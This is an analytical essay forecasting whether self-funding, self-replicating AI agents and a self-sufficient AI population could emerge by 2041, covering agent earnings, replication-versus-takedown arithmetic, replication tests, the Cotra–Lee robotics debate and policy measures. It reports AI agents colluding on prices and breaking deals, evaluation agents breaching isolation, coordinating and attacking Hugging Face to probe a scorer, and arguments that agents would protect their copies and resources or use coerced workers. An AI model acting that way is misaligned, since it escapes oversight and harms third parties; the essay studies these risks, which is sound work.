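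In a competitive version of the vending simulation, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This is about 18% of the human estimate, though competition may have reduced what any player could make. A model can now keep a simple business solvent for a simulated year, which older models often couldn't do, but real customers may behave differently from simulated ones.

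In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock and set the prices, and people filled the shelves. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's account of the trial, reports that the shop lost money, partly because the model sold goods below cost and agreed to discounts. In a later trial, newer models with better tools lost money in far fewer weeks.

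Futurism describes a newspaper's trial in which one agent ran a kiosk in the newspaper's offices and another acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Even if the kiosk had made a profit, that would have been weak evidence of independence, because people provided the premises, the starting money and the physical labour.

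Most other reported income also involved a person. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the author asked Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments are planning. It then read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. If the business succeeds, it will show that an agent can do nearly all the work. But the business may still depend heavily on the author's four hours a year, if he uses them to sign contracts, open accounts and prove who he is.

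Qu and colleagues mention an agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run. Running that model continuously for a week would cost about $168, leaving about $32 of the income for other expenses. The $200 figure comes from a LinkedIn post by the person who built the agent.

Cryptocurrency reduces an agent's need for a person, because whoever has the secret key to a wallet controls the money in it and no bank has to check anyone's identity. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents can now hold such wallets. Some providers of language models and servers accept payment from agents, though having a wallet doesn't give an agent an income.

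Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024, may be the closest anyone has come to self-funding agents. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), its agents hold their own wallets and social-media accounts, issue crypto tokens to pay their running costs, and breed successors. Some have survived market pressure, while others have gone extinct. Sealed hardware can keep an agent's keys secret even from the person who deployed it.

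Most people who buy such tokens presumably hope to resell them at a higher price. The agents' income therefore depends partly on their novelty, and interest could disappear quickly. Qu and colleagues call most such agents fragile because they depend on a single source of income, usually joke currencies known as meme coins. Nobody seems to have published financial accounts showing that an agent paid all its bills for a year by doing work it found itself.

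### Making copies faster than others remove them

An agent that can pay for one server still stops when the host closes its account. For a lineage of copies to persist, Qu and colleagues require that

λ_spawn > λ_takedown,

where λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies appear and λ_takedown is the rate at which hosts, police or anyone else remove them.

Suppose each copy makes another every 10 days on average and survives for 12.5 days on average. The daily rates are then 0.10 and 0.08, so the condition holds and the expected number of copies grows. A lineage that starts with one copy nevertheless has an 80% chance of dying out, because somebody may remove that copy before it reproduces. In general, if removals are unrelated, a lineage of *n* copies dies out with probability

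(λ_takedown/λ_spawn)^*n*.

For ten copies this is about 11%. A lineage is therefore most likely to die out in its early days, which is also when stopping it takes the least effort. If removals outpace new copies, every lineage eventually dies out, but a large one might still last the year that the sample criteria require.

The rate of copying also depends on earnings. Suppose it costs $60 to rent and set up a new machine. The agent that makes $2 a day can afford one copy every 30 days, so copies must survive for more than 30 days on average for their number to grow. An agent that only breaks even can't pay for any copies. Stolen computing would remove this limit, but it would give the victim a reason to look for the agent.

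The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has studied whether models have the skills to replicate. Its *RepliBench* (2025) divides replication into obtaining money and computing power, copying out the model's weights, installing them on another machine, and keeping the copy running. The models tested could rent cloud servers and copy weights out of poorly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

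The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The Institute still considered models unlikely to self-replicate in real-world conditions. That judgment predates all the models that now lead the freelance index, so it may be out of date.

A 60% success rate on separate tasks doesn't mean that a model would complete the whole process 60% of the time. The tests also ran in controlled settings where no hosting company or police force was looking for the copies, so they give some evidence of how fast new copies might appear but almost none of how fast people would remove them.

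*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software designed to buy servers and copy itself onto them. After a person starts the first node, the only control is a set of economic parameters that each copy inherits. Before any full-scale release, the researchers tested the code on replicas of the Bitcoin network and of a server rental market, not the real ones. The test combined payment and replication, which most others don't, but the nodes only distribute files, a much simpler business than freelance work.

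A copy of an AI agent also needs a language model. It can rent one from a provider, which can cut off its access, or run its own copy of the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the weights of the three models that score highest on the freelance index. An agent based on one of those models would have to keep renting it or steal the weights. An agent based on an open-weight model would be harder to shut down but would probably earn less.

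Computing costs also limit how far agents can spread. Ball calls the cost of running language models a fortunate fact, because it prevents them from multiplying without limit as ordinary software can. A computer worm can spread to a thousand machines by using a little of each machine's spare capacity, but somebody has to pay for a thousand times as much specialised hardware to run a thousand copies of a large language model as to run one.

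### Acting without instructions

Agents can already work for days without supervision. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic says one of its engineers asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents that worked around the clock for eight days and produced a system that runs on a laptop. The engineer chose the goal and Anthropic paid for the computing, so this impressive case demonstrates only task autonomy.

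Agents also do things nobody asked for in pursuit of goals people gave them. In the vending competition, the models could email each other under pseudonyms, and they began to coordinate their prices. Vending Times reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Nobody had told the models to fix prices or to break a price agreement, but they were still pursuing their assigned goal of making money from vending machines.

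The most serious known case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation. METR, which investigated the incident independently, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

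The incident is strong evidence that agents can coordinate on a large scale against their developer's wishes, but much weaker evidence that they have goals of their own, because the test had given them a reason to care about the scorer. An agent that breaks rules to do better at an assigned task is still pursuing that task. Shiller's free agent has no assigned role, so it would have to behave quite differently.

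The agents never copied themselves off OpenAI's computers, though Ball says this would have been rational if they had wanted to survive a shutdown. They had little reason to leave, since OpenAI was paying for all the computing they used and they may not have expected anyone to stop them. Their staying is therefore weak evidence that they had no wish to survive, because agents that would try to escape only when threatened would probably have behaved the same way.

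Ball expects such threats to matter eventually. He argues that any sufficiently capable agent with a long-term objective may protect its money, computing power and copies, whether or not it wants freedom, because losing them would make the objective harder to achieve. A forecaster who accepts this argument should expect more escape attempts as companies give agents longer assignments. The events of July provide little evidence for or against the argument, since the agents were working on an evaluation with a limited scope.

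The incident is rare evidence of how quickly people respond. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably been responsible. Had it known sooner, OpenAI could have stopped the agents by turning off its own machines. If the agents had been renting servers from several companies, somebody would first have had to find them. But one incident can't establish a typical response time, and companies will probably watch their agents more closely after this one.

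### Whether the pieces fit together

Qu and colleagues think a self-sovereign agent could be built mostly from existing technology. Agents can do some paid work, cryptocurrency wallets can hold the proceeds, cloud companies rent out servers automatically, and software can test and install its own updates. Ball goes further and suspects that today's best AI systems may already have all the necessary capabilities. If so, the first self-sovereign agent could appear soon after someone seriously tries to build one.

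Combining the parts is probably harder than this suggests, because each test gives the agent something that another test measures. The freelance index provides projects and a budget, the replication tests remove the need to earn a living, and the July agents had OpenAI's computers. An independent agent would need to do everything at once on a single budget, so spending on checking its work or hiding from investigators would leave less for making copies.

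An independent agent would also have to adapt when a platform bans it or a kind of work stops paying. Qu and colleagues describe how an agent might do this by monitoring its results, proposing a change, testing it, and reversing it if performance falls. They admit that reliable self-modification is still an open problem and that attempts to self-improve can damage abilities the agent already had. If a company's agent breaks itself this way, an engineer can restore it, but an independent agent might have no working copy left that could notice the mistake.

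Long periods of work create a similar problem because agents often treat their own earlier output as reliable, so a small error at the start can spread through everything that follows. Qu and colleagues list this among the barriers that larger models alone won't remove. The eight-day operating system project suggests that agents are getting better at managing such errors, at least in programming, where they can run the code to check it. An agent that misjudges which clients will pay, however, may not find out until it has lost the money.

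But the tests may understate what an independent agent could do. Companies usually forbid their agents to commit fraud, and benchmarks don't count stolen money as income. Ball expects many self-sovereign agents to turn to crime because it can pay better than gig work. An agent could also go dormant when it earns too little, since storing files costs far less than running a language model. And thousands of people could each release an agent, though only one would have to last for the forecast to come true.

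For a fifteen-year forecast, the evidence on earning is more informative than the evidence on persistence, because nobody has yet had to shut down an agent that could pay for its own replacement. The best acceptance rate on the freelance index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months, and costs are falling quickly. A sceptic who gives agents only a 60% chance of ever covering their costs by 2041 needs a specific reason to expect that progress to stall, or to expect competition and identity checks to take away their income. Identity checks are the more plausible obstacle, because improving a model does not by itself give it a legal identity.

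## The dispute over AI that could survive without humans

Even an agent that pays all its own bills depends on people for its hardware. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an exchange published by the magazine Asterisk in 2026, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when a self-sufficient AI population, one that could outlast humanity, will exist. Cotra, who proposed this milestone, works on risk assessment at METR. Lee writes the newsletter Understanding AI and has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots. They are forecasting the same event, so differences in wording can't explain much of the gap.

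### Two forecasts of one event

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years, and she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that there might be one within five. Lee puts the chance of one within twenty years below 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

To compare them over fifteen years, take "more likely than not" as exactly 50% and "less than 10%" as exactly 10%, and assume that each forecaster's hazard rate is constant. The chances are then

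Cotra: 1 − 0.5^(15/10) ≈ 65%

Lee: 1 − 0.9^(15/20) ≈ 8%.

The conversion is fair to Cotra, who calls hers a 50% forecast. It probably overstates Lee's estimate. A constant hazard that gives 10% after twenty years would put his median about 132 years away, not fifty. If his hazard starts at zero and rises in a straight line, the median comes after 51 years and the fifteen-year chance is 6%. (Even this curve leaves no room for "never".)

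The arithmetic mean of 65% and 8% is about 36%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 28%. Neither forecaster believes a figure close to these. Suppose someone adopts 36% because they think Cotra and Lee are equally likely to be right. Evidence that is four times as likely if Cotra is right as if Lee is right would raise their forecast to 53%, and evidence favoring Lee by the same ratio would lower it to 19%. Identifying such evidence requires knowing why the two disagree, which the pooled figure doesn't show.

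Cotra has a better-documented forecasting record than Lee. She came third among more than 400 participants in a survey of forecasts about AI in 2025, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*. But the survey covered only one year, and Lee's main objections are about robots and factories over decades.

### Minds or bodies

Lee doesn't think humanoid robots are anywhere close to replacing people. Cotra replies that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of them, so the question is why they aren't very useful. She suspects their software limits them more than their hardware, as she thinks was the case for self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could quickly make existing robots much more useful.

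Lee attributes more of the problem to the robot's body, especially the hand. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, while a robot that dances well may crush what it picks up. Clara Collier, who moderated the exchange, mentioned the common reply that robots might make up for a poor sense of touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars make up for inferior cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers.

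Tesla's experience with its Optimus robot supports both. The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reports that the company increased production roughly tenfold in a few months but still struggles to make the robots reliably. Playtech's *Tesla Optimus se lovește de o problemă neașteptată*, which summarises that report, adds that the hand and forearm contain more than 100 screws and other small parts. Workers still do much of the assembly by hand, and some touch sensors have failed. Optimus can also take days to learn a basic task, and it may behave unpredictably in situations it wasn't trained for. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Elon Musk postponed customer deliveries until late 2027, citing problems with the robot's hands, durability and AI.

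The two problems may also be connected. In Smith's *Handle with care*, an article written for the cloud company Nebius, Rich Walker of the robot-hand maker Shadow Robot says developers have far less data on touch than on vision, for which they had YouTube. He also says they have no engineering science of touch yet from which to work out what sensing a given object requires. Walker sells robot hands, so he has a commercial interest in saying they matter. But if he is right, robots need better hands to collect the data that would train better minds, and Cotra's bottleneck would be hard to remove before Lee's.

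### Repair and cost

Lee says a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Six years earlier, he saw delivery robots from the company Starship at George Mason University. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that poor reliability, maintenance and thin profit margins slowed their spread.

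Cotra wants to know whether anyone could build a great robotic hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, which often falls as production grows. If not, more production won't necessarily help.

Tesla's robotic hands cost more than $6,000 each and lasted only six weeks when robots practised sorting parcels, according to 时代周报's *单只成本超6000美元，只能用6周！马斯克也解不开的机器人灵巧手到底难在哪？* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article that relays another outlet's reporting. Replacement parts for one working robot came to nearly $100,000 a year, which few companies would pay to replace a parcel sorter.

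If every human died, wages would no longer matter, but robots would still wear out. If keeping one robot running for a year took more than a robot-year of work, including the mining and manufacturing for its spare parts, the robots couldn't maintain their numbers. Durability can therefore determine whether a robot population is self-sufficient. It can also make up for clumsiness. Lee thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after machines were redesigned with bigger knobs.

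### How fast production could grow

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Cotra asked whether forecasters should extrapolate, as they do for solar panels and batteries, once everyone agrees that the robots' bodies are good enough and production is doubling every year. Lee agreed that costs and output become quite predictable at that point, but he doesn't think reliability does. He says Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

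Shipments of humanoid robots are growing, though the counts differ. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026 and forecasts over 50,000 for the year. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites another research firm's count of 19,100 for the same six months, up from 5,100 a year earlier. A Chinese industry body claims that China alone shipped more than 40,000, but it didn't disclose how it counted them (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*).

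Suppose that companies make 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and double production every year. Total output would pass one million in 2030, 100 million in 2036 and one billion in 2040, and would reach even Lee's higher number before October 2041. The early part of this curve is close to industry expectations. Annual production would be 800,000 robots in 2030, while IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 that year and Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million.

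The later part is much harder to believe, since it requires factories to make about 820 million robots in 2040 alone. The number of ordinary industrial robots in use has grown far more slowly, taking almost seven years to double, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The roboticist Rodney Brooks warns that getting a technology to work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

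Most humanoid robots also don't yet do the work that a self-sufficient population would need. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of shipments went to entertainment, research and data collection, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. The firm that WAM cites classed over 70% as industrial or commercial, but that category may include robots hired out for shows. Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports that carmakers were testing only a handful or a few dozen in their plants. Many existing applications still need a person to control the robot remotely, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The trend in useful robots that Cotra would extrapolate may therefore have barely started.

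### Chip factories and the last 1%

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of specialists know things nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. An AI population would need the same knowledge.

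Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI systems to do these jobs because automating them is profitable, and that by then AI may be intelligent enough to work out the rest from textbooks and experiments. Lee questions whether it would be profitable, since a factory that replaced its staff would save their salaries but might not make chips any faster. Cotra replies that the profit would come from building more factories. She expects demand for AI chips to outgrow what TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, can supply, and Collier adds that the United States lacks trained people to run new plants. Lee agrees that companies will try to automate such work.

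His thought experiment removes the workers from today's factories, whereas Cotra imagines factories where AI systems have already worked for years. Her scenario is more likely to fail further up the supply chain, where a small supplier of some chemical or spare part may have little reason to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do these jobs, much as language models learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time.

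Lee expects companies to stop short of full automation, because it is usually cheaper to bolt a specialised robot to the factory floor and pay someone to bring it parts than to buy a humanoid robot to do both. People would keep the last 1% of the work, which would have to be done all over the world, at a mine in Chile, up telephone poles and in crawl spaces. So far factories have followed this path. The International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026) give a world average of 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. Even South Korea, which leads with 1,066, has about nine workers for every robot. These ratios show how many people remain, but not what share of tasks the robots do.

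Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. If the number were 30 million, for example, automating 99% of their work would still leave 300,000 full-time jobs. A self-sufficient population of AIs would have to do all the essential ones, so a supply chain could be 99% automated and still fail soon after people died.

Much of the gap between the two forecasts comes from how long this last stage takes. Cotra says Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. In Planned Obsolescence, she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would then delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years. She argues that the industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology, and that AI companies could take over the work of slow suppliers. Lee allows 10 to 20 years, starting only once a capable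 robot exists. Waymo seems the better guide for work in mines and on power lines, but Cotra's argument is more convincing for chip design, where companies already have AI tools and strong reasons to use them.

### Routes without humanoid robots

Cotra suggests that superintelligent systems in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, so she doesn't assume that humanoid robots come first. In Planned Obsolescence, she imagines these machines as similar to bacteria, replicating within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. They could bypass much of the present supply chain, so Lee's objections about hands, mines and spare parts might not apply.

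Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way to survive without humans, but thinks it might require a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop. He compares the problem to building a bird. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but engineers are still far from building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Human bodies can also heal a cut finger, which steel and plastic can't do.

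Nobody has built anything like these machines, and neither forecaster gives this route its own probability. Suppose someone gives the robot route an 8% chance of succeeding by 2041 and the other route an independent 20% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 26%. To reach Cotra's 65%, they would have to give the other route 62%. Someone who shares Lee's doubts about robots therefore needs high confidence in rapid scientific discovery by AI to reach an estimate near Cotra's.

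### What would change their minds

Collier asked both of them what they would look for over the next two or three years. The table lists their answers next to the evidence from 2026.

| Observation | Effect on their forecasts | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Better robotic hands | Cotra would follow the trend to judge the robot route | Tesla is redesigning its touch sensors; no agreed measure of dexterity |
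| Many more humanoid robots, even mediocre ones | Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner | Shipments roughly quadrupled in a year, from a small base |
| Cheaper robots that are easier to repair | Lee would expect it sooner | Parts for one Tesla robot reportedly cost nearly $100,000 a year |
| No progress in general-purpose robot control | Cotra would expect the robot route to take longer | Optimus can need days to learn a basic task |
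| Robots of any kind taking over more of the AI supply chain | Cotra expects this, and would lengthen her forecast without it | Factories use 9% more industrial robots than a year earlier; nobody has mapped the whole chain |
| Rapid progress in robotics but few humanoid robots | Lee would conclude that people remain essential | Over 600,000 industrial robots installed in 2025, against about 7,000 humanoids sold for professional use |

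The growth in shipments counts against Lee by his own test, though he might reasonably discount robots bought for shows and research. The evidence on repair and actual use supports him. Neither forecaster named a threshold, such as a number of robots working in factories by 2029, so in three years both could conclude from the same data that they were right.

### A small human workforce

Cotra considers full self-sufficiency a late milestone and thinks weaker ones will matter more for policy. In one of these weaker milestones, people with no special training wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever physical work an AI tells them to. The AI supplies the expertise, so no human needs to understand how a chip factory works.

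Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he hopes people would refuse. If it becomes possible exactly ten years earlier, its chance by 2041 is about 15% under the rising-hazard version of his forecast, still far below Cotra's figure for the harder event.

They also disagree about the size of the workforce. Cotra suggests a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee first guesses tens of millions. He later says he isn't sure of the number but is confident it exceeds thousands, because the remaining jobs would be scattered across many places and industries.

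The number of people an AI population needs to keep running affects whether AI systems could take control. If it needs tens of millions, they could bring it down by stopping work, and it would be hard to coerce them all or keep their role secret. Cotra worries that once a few hundred or a few thousand people are enough, AI systems could rely on coerced workers or willing defectors. An AI population that relied on them would fail her test for self-sufficiency, since it would collapse if those workers died, but it could already be independent of human direction.

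Cotra would like someone to map the AI supply chain, count the people it can't do without and track that number over time. The count would be hard to settle as it approaches zero. In Planned Obsolescence, she expects an ambiguous period in which people still do odd jobs and nobody knows whether AI systems could replace them.

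## How release, prevention and law change the probability

The probability of independent AI agents depends partly on what people choose to do. Someone has to build a capable agent, and someone has to release it or fail to contain it. Hosting companies, payment firms and governments decide how hard to try to stop it. These choices matter most for self-sovereign agents, which one person might be able to release.

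### What makes release more likely

Companies want agents that need less supervision, because supervision costs money. In early 2025, according to *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, technology companies were holding back agents that could buy things on their own, since an agent connected to a bank account could empty it. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* notes that by 2026 Google and Coinbase both had protocols for payments that machines initiate. Commercial demand gives agents many of the skills they would need to operate on their own, but it doesn't make them independent, because customers who pay for an agent want it to work for them.

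A developer might still profit from releasing an agent. Qu and colleagues argue that many of the risks to a working agent come from platforms that suspend its account or change their rules, so an agent that relies on no single platform should earn more reliably. They describe an arrangement in which each copy keeps a private wallet for its own costs and pays part of its surplus to the developer, like a tax. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear earlier than ones that don't. Such an agent could meet the sample criteria, since nobody funds or instructs it, even though a person receives part of its earnings.

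Careless instructions could have the same result. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a report on "sovereign agents" in November 2026. According to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie*, he thinks an agent might become sovereign because somebody told it to survive or gave it a task that never ends. The agent might also conclude that surviving is the best way to complete its mission.

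With open-weight models, anyone with enough hardware could release an independent agent, not only a few companies. Developers can't recall downloaded weights or monitor how people use them. CNAS (2026) describes US government tests in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Someone who wanted to release an agent that supported itself through fraud could therefore easily find a model that would comply.

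Some people have already tried to build agents of this kind. In February 2026 a group called Conway Research launched a platform for them, and its open-source program Automaton is supposed to pay for its own existence, improve itself and replicate without a human. COAI Research's *Position* quotes its tagline, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Hayum considers the agents of that time limited but says their abilities have advanced considerably since. The project was only nine months old in November, so no Automaton could have completed a year by then. But it shows that people will publish such software openly, so the sceptic's 80% for release or escape in the five-condition example looks a little low.

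Accidental escapes have so far been only partial. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, writes that AI agents have broken out of their own environments and into other people's, but that full escape is still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

### Is it inevitable?

In *On the Loose*, published in Hyperdimensional around the start of September 2026, Dean Ball calls the arrival of self-sovereign AI inevitable, which is a stronger claim than a 70% forecast. Ball was a White House adviser and, according to Persuasion, the main staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan.

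He argues that developers won't leave out the necessary abilities, because customers pay for some of them and the rest come with making models more intelligent and better at long tasks. Alignment, meaning training that makes a model behave as intended, might make one company's agents less likely to leave, but nobody can impose it on every AI company. The people he has met who plan to release swarms of these agents would do so either as performance art or because they believe computation is only mathematics and so can't be unsafe. He thinks a ban on open-weight models wouldn't prevent any of this, and that people may need such models to defend themselves.

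Ball doesn't name the people he met, so nobody else can judge whether they are skilled enough or whether they will go through with it. He also gives no deadline beyond "sooner or later" and "probably soon". A reader could agree with every step of his argument and still give the event a 40% chance by 2041.

Qu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about control by governments and cloud companies. They think such control "affects prevalence, not existence" because an agent can spread across providers and countries. Independent agents could still exist under such control, but it also affects the probability that any do. Suppose every released agent has the same small chance of lasting a year, independent of the others. The table shows how many releases it would take to make at least one survivor likely.

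| Chance that one agent lasts a year | Releases needed for a 70% chance | Releases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | 59 |
| 1% | 120 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,204 | 2,995 |

If people release 300 agents and each has a 1% chance of lasting a year, the probability that at least one does is 95%. A law that deterred nine out of ten releasers would leave 30 releases and lower the probability to 26%, so making agents rarer can make it likely that none lasts a year. If there is a 30% chance of a defence that would stop every agent, the forecast can't exceed 70%, however many agents people release.

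Prevention will fail within fifteen years only if models good enough to support themselves escape or reach people willing to release them. Some hosts and payment services must also keep serving customers they can't identify. After getting out once, an agent still has to find a host every day for a year, so the common saying that defenders have to succeed every time and an attacker only once overstates the agent's advantage.

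People have gone ahead with some widely opposed uses of technology but not, as far as we know, with others. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, despite a broad scientific consensus against it and only about six years after the editing method appeared. By contrast, nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human in the thirty years since Dolly the sheep. Laws may deserve little of the credit for this, since cloning people may be very difficult and few may want it. Releasing an AI agent takes less equipment and fewer helpers than gene-editing a baby or cloning a person.

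International rivalry helps people who release independent agents. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that when the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, other countries worried mainly that Washington could switch off technology they depended on, which strengthened their case for having their own. More independent suppliers would presumably give an unwanted agent more places to run. The paper also suggests that serious cross-border harm could push governments back towards cooperation. Ball told Robert Wiblin that democratic governments are more or less meant to be reactive. If he is right, strict controls will probably arrive only after an agent has caused trouble, and by then one may already have operated independently for a year.

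### Measures in force and measures on paper

Much of what might lower the probability is voluntary or still a proposal.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on work platforms | In use, at each company's discretion | Agents may find people to pass them |
| Stronger legal checks on identity and payments | Proposed by CNAS | Services in countries that don't join |
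| Permanent identifiers for agents | Proposed by Ball | Nobody has built the system |
| Monitoring by developers | In use; the newest US guidance is voluntary | Doesn't reach downloaded models |
| Training pauses and delayed releases | Voluntary and temporary | Competitors may continue |
| Limits on open-weight models | Proposed | Earlier models stay available |
| Liability aimed at those who release agents | Proposed by CNAS | Anonymous releasers |
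| Not building fully autonomous agents | Proposed by Mitchell and colleagues | Relies on developers agreeing |

Online platforms already use identity verification and puzzles that are hard for machines, and they ban accounts that look automated. Qu and colleagues consider these measures a significant barrier to an agent that has to earn its own money. But some sellers of computing power and model access take cryptocurrency, and an agent can already hire people for errands through a site called RentAHuman. It could presumably also hire someone to pass an identity check. Qu and colleagues suggest stricter checks, monitoring for unusual automated purchases of servers, and making fully automated accounts more expensive to run.

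Ball proposes giving every agent a permanent number, like an American's Social Security number. Most numbers would lead back to a responsible human. A self-sovereign agent would have its own, and could trade freely until it committed a crime, after which businesses would refuse to deal with it and its assets would be frozen. He admits that nobody is close to building this. Such a system could raise or lower the forecast probability. Criminal agents would find it harder to survive, but honest ones would find customers and hosts more easily, and the forecast requires only one agent to last the year. A public register would also make it much easier to confirm that an agent had done so.

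Developers can shut down an agent on their own computers if they notice what it is doing. Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents on 13 July 2026. ITWeb reports that the agents then began targeting OpenAI's own systems, until OpenAI's monitoring flagged them on 19 July. On 16 October three US agencies published voluntary practices for "control incidents", in which a highly capable agent breaks the limits on its task or oversight without anyone telling it to. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* says the guidance is mainly for training and evaluation. The guidance might prevent some escapes, but it does nothing about a person who deliberately releases an open-weight model.

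The companies have also shown that they can slow down. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, Reuters relayed a report that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. A one-month delay barely changes a fifteen-year forecast, lowering a 70% estimate to 69.8% if the hazard is constant. The pauses matter more if companies used them to build lasting safeguards, but War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* warns that the industry's calls to slow down could turn into "performative restraint".

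Limits on open-weight models would have a more lasting effect, though only on future models. Hayum wants the United States to lead an international effort to restrict open-weight models. CFG's *Beyond the binary* instead proposes a tiered system in which developers could share more capable models once they had demonstrated that the models were safe.

Mitchell and colleagues would stop the development of fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. With less autonomous agents, the developer controls which code the agent can use and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may get around such blocks in ways nobody foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues find many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and no clear benefit. As a warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers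 reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and only human cross-checking revealed the mistake. They recommend agents that remain under partial human control, with reliable ways to override them and verify that they stay within bounds.

Their definition covers a different event, since a company could own, fund and host an agent that writes unrestricted code. Still, if developers followed the advice, fewer systems could escape or adapt to operating alone. But the argument depends on people wanting to avoid harm, and Ball's acquaintances either don't believe in the harm or don't mind it.

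Some laws apply before an agent becomes independent. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including a model that evades its developer's control. ITWeb's claim that no regulation in force addresses an agent that funds and copies itself therefore seems too sweeping. Once an agent is independent, enforcement targets whoever deployed it, which deters identifiable companies with assets much more than anonymous enthusiasts.

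### Independence without legal standing

A legal person can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny this status to AI, but neither law stops a program from running. An agent can keep its money in a cryptocurrency wallet, and a client can pay it for a finished logo without checking whether the contract is enforceable. An agent could therefore be independent without legal standing, as a wild animal is. Bans on personhood should barely change a forecast of self-sovereign agents, unless the forecast counts only legally recognized agents, which the bans would rule out.

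There may also be a way around these legal barriers. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in the mid-2010s that existing company law could let software run a firm without being a legal person itself, because the company would be the legal person. Someone sets up a limited liability company with an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever a given program decides. The founder then withdraws, leaving the company with no human members.

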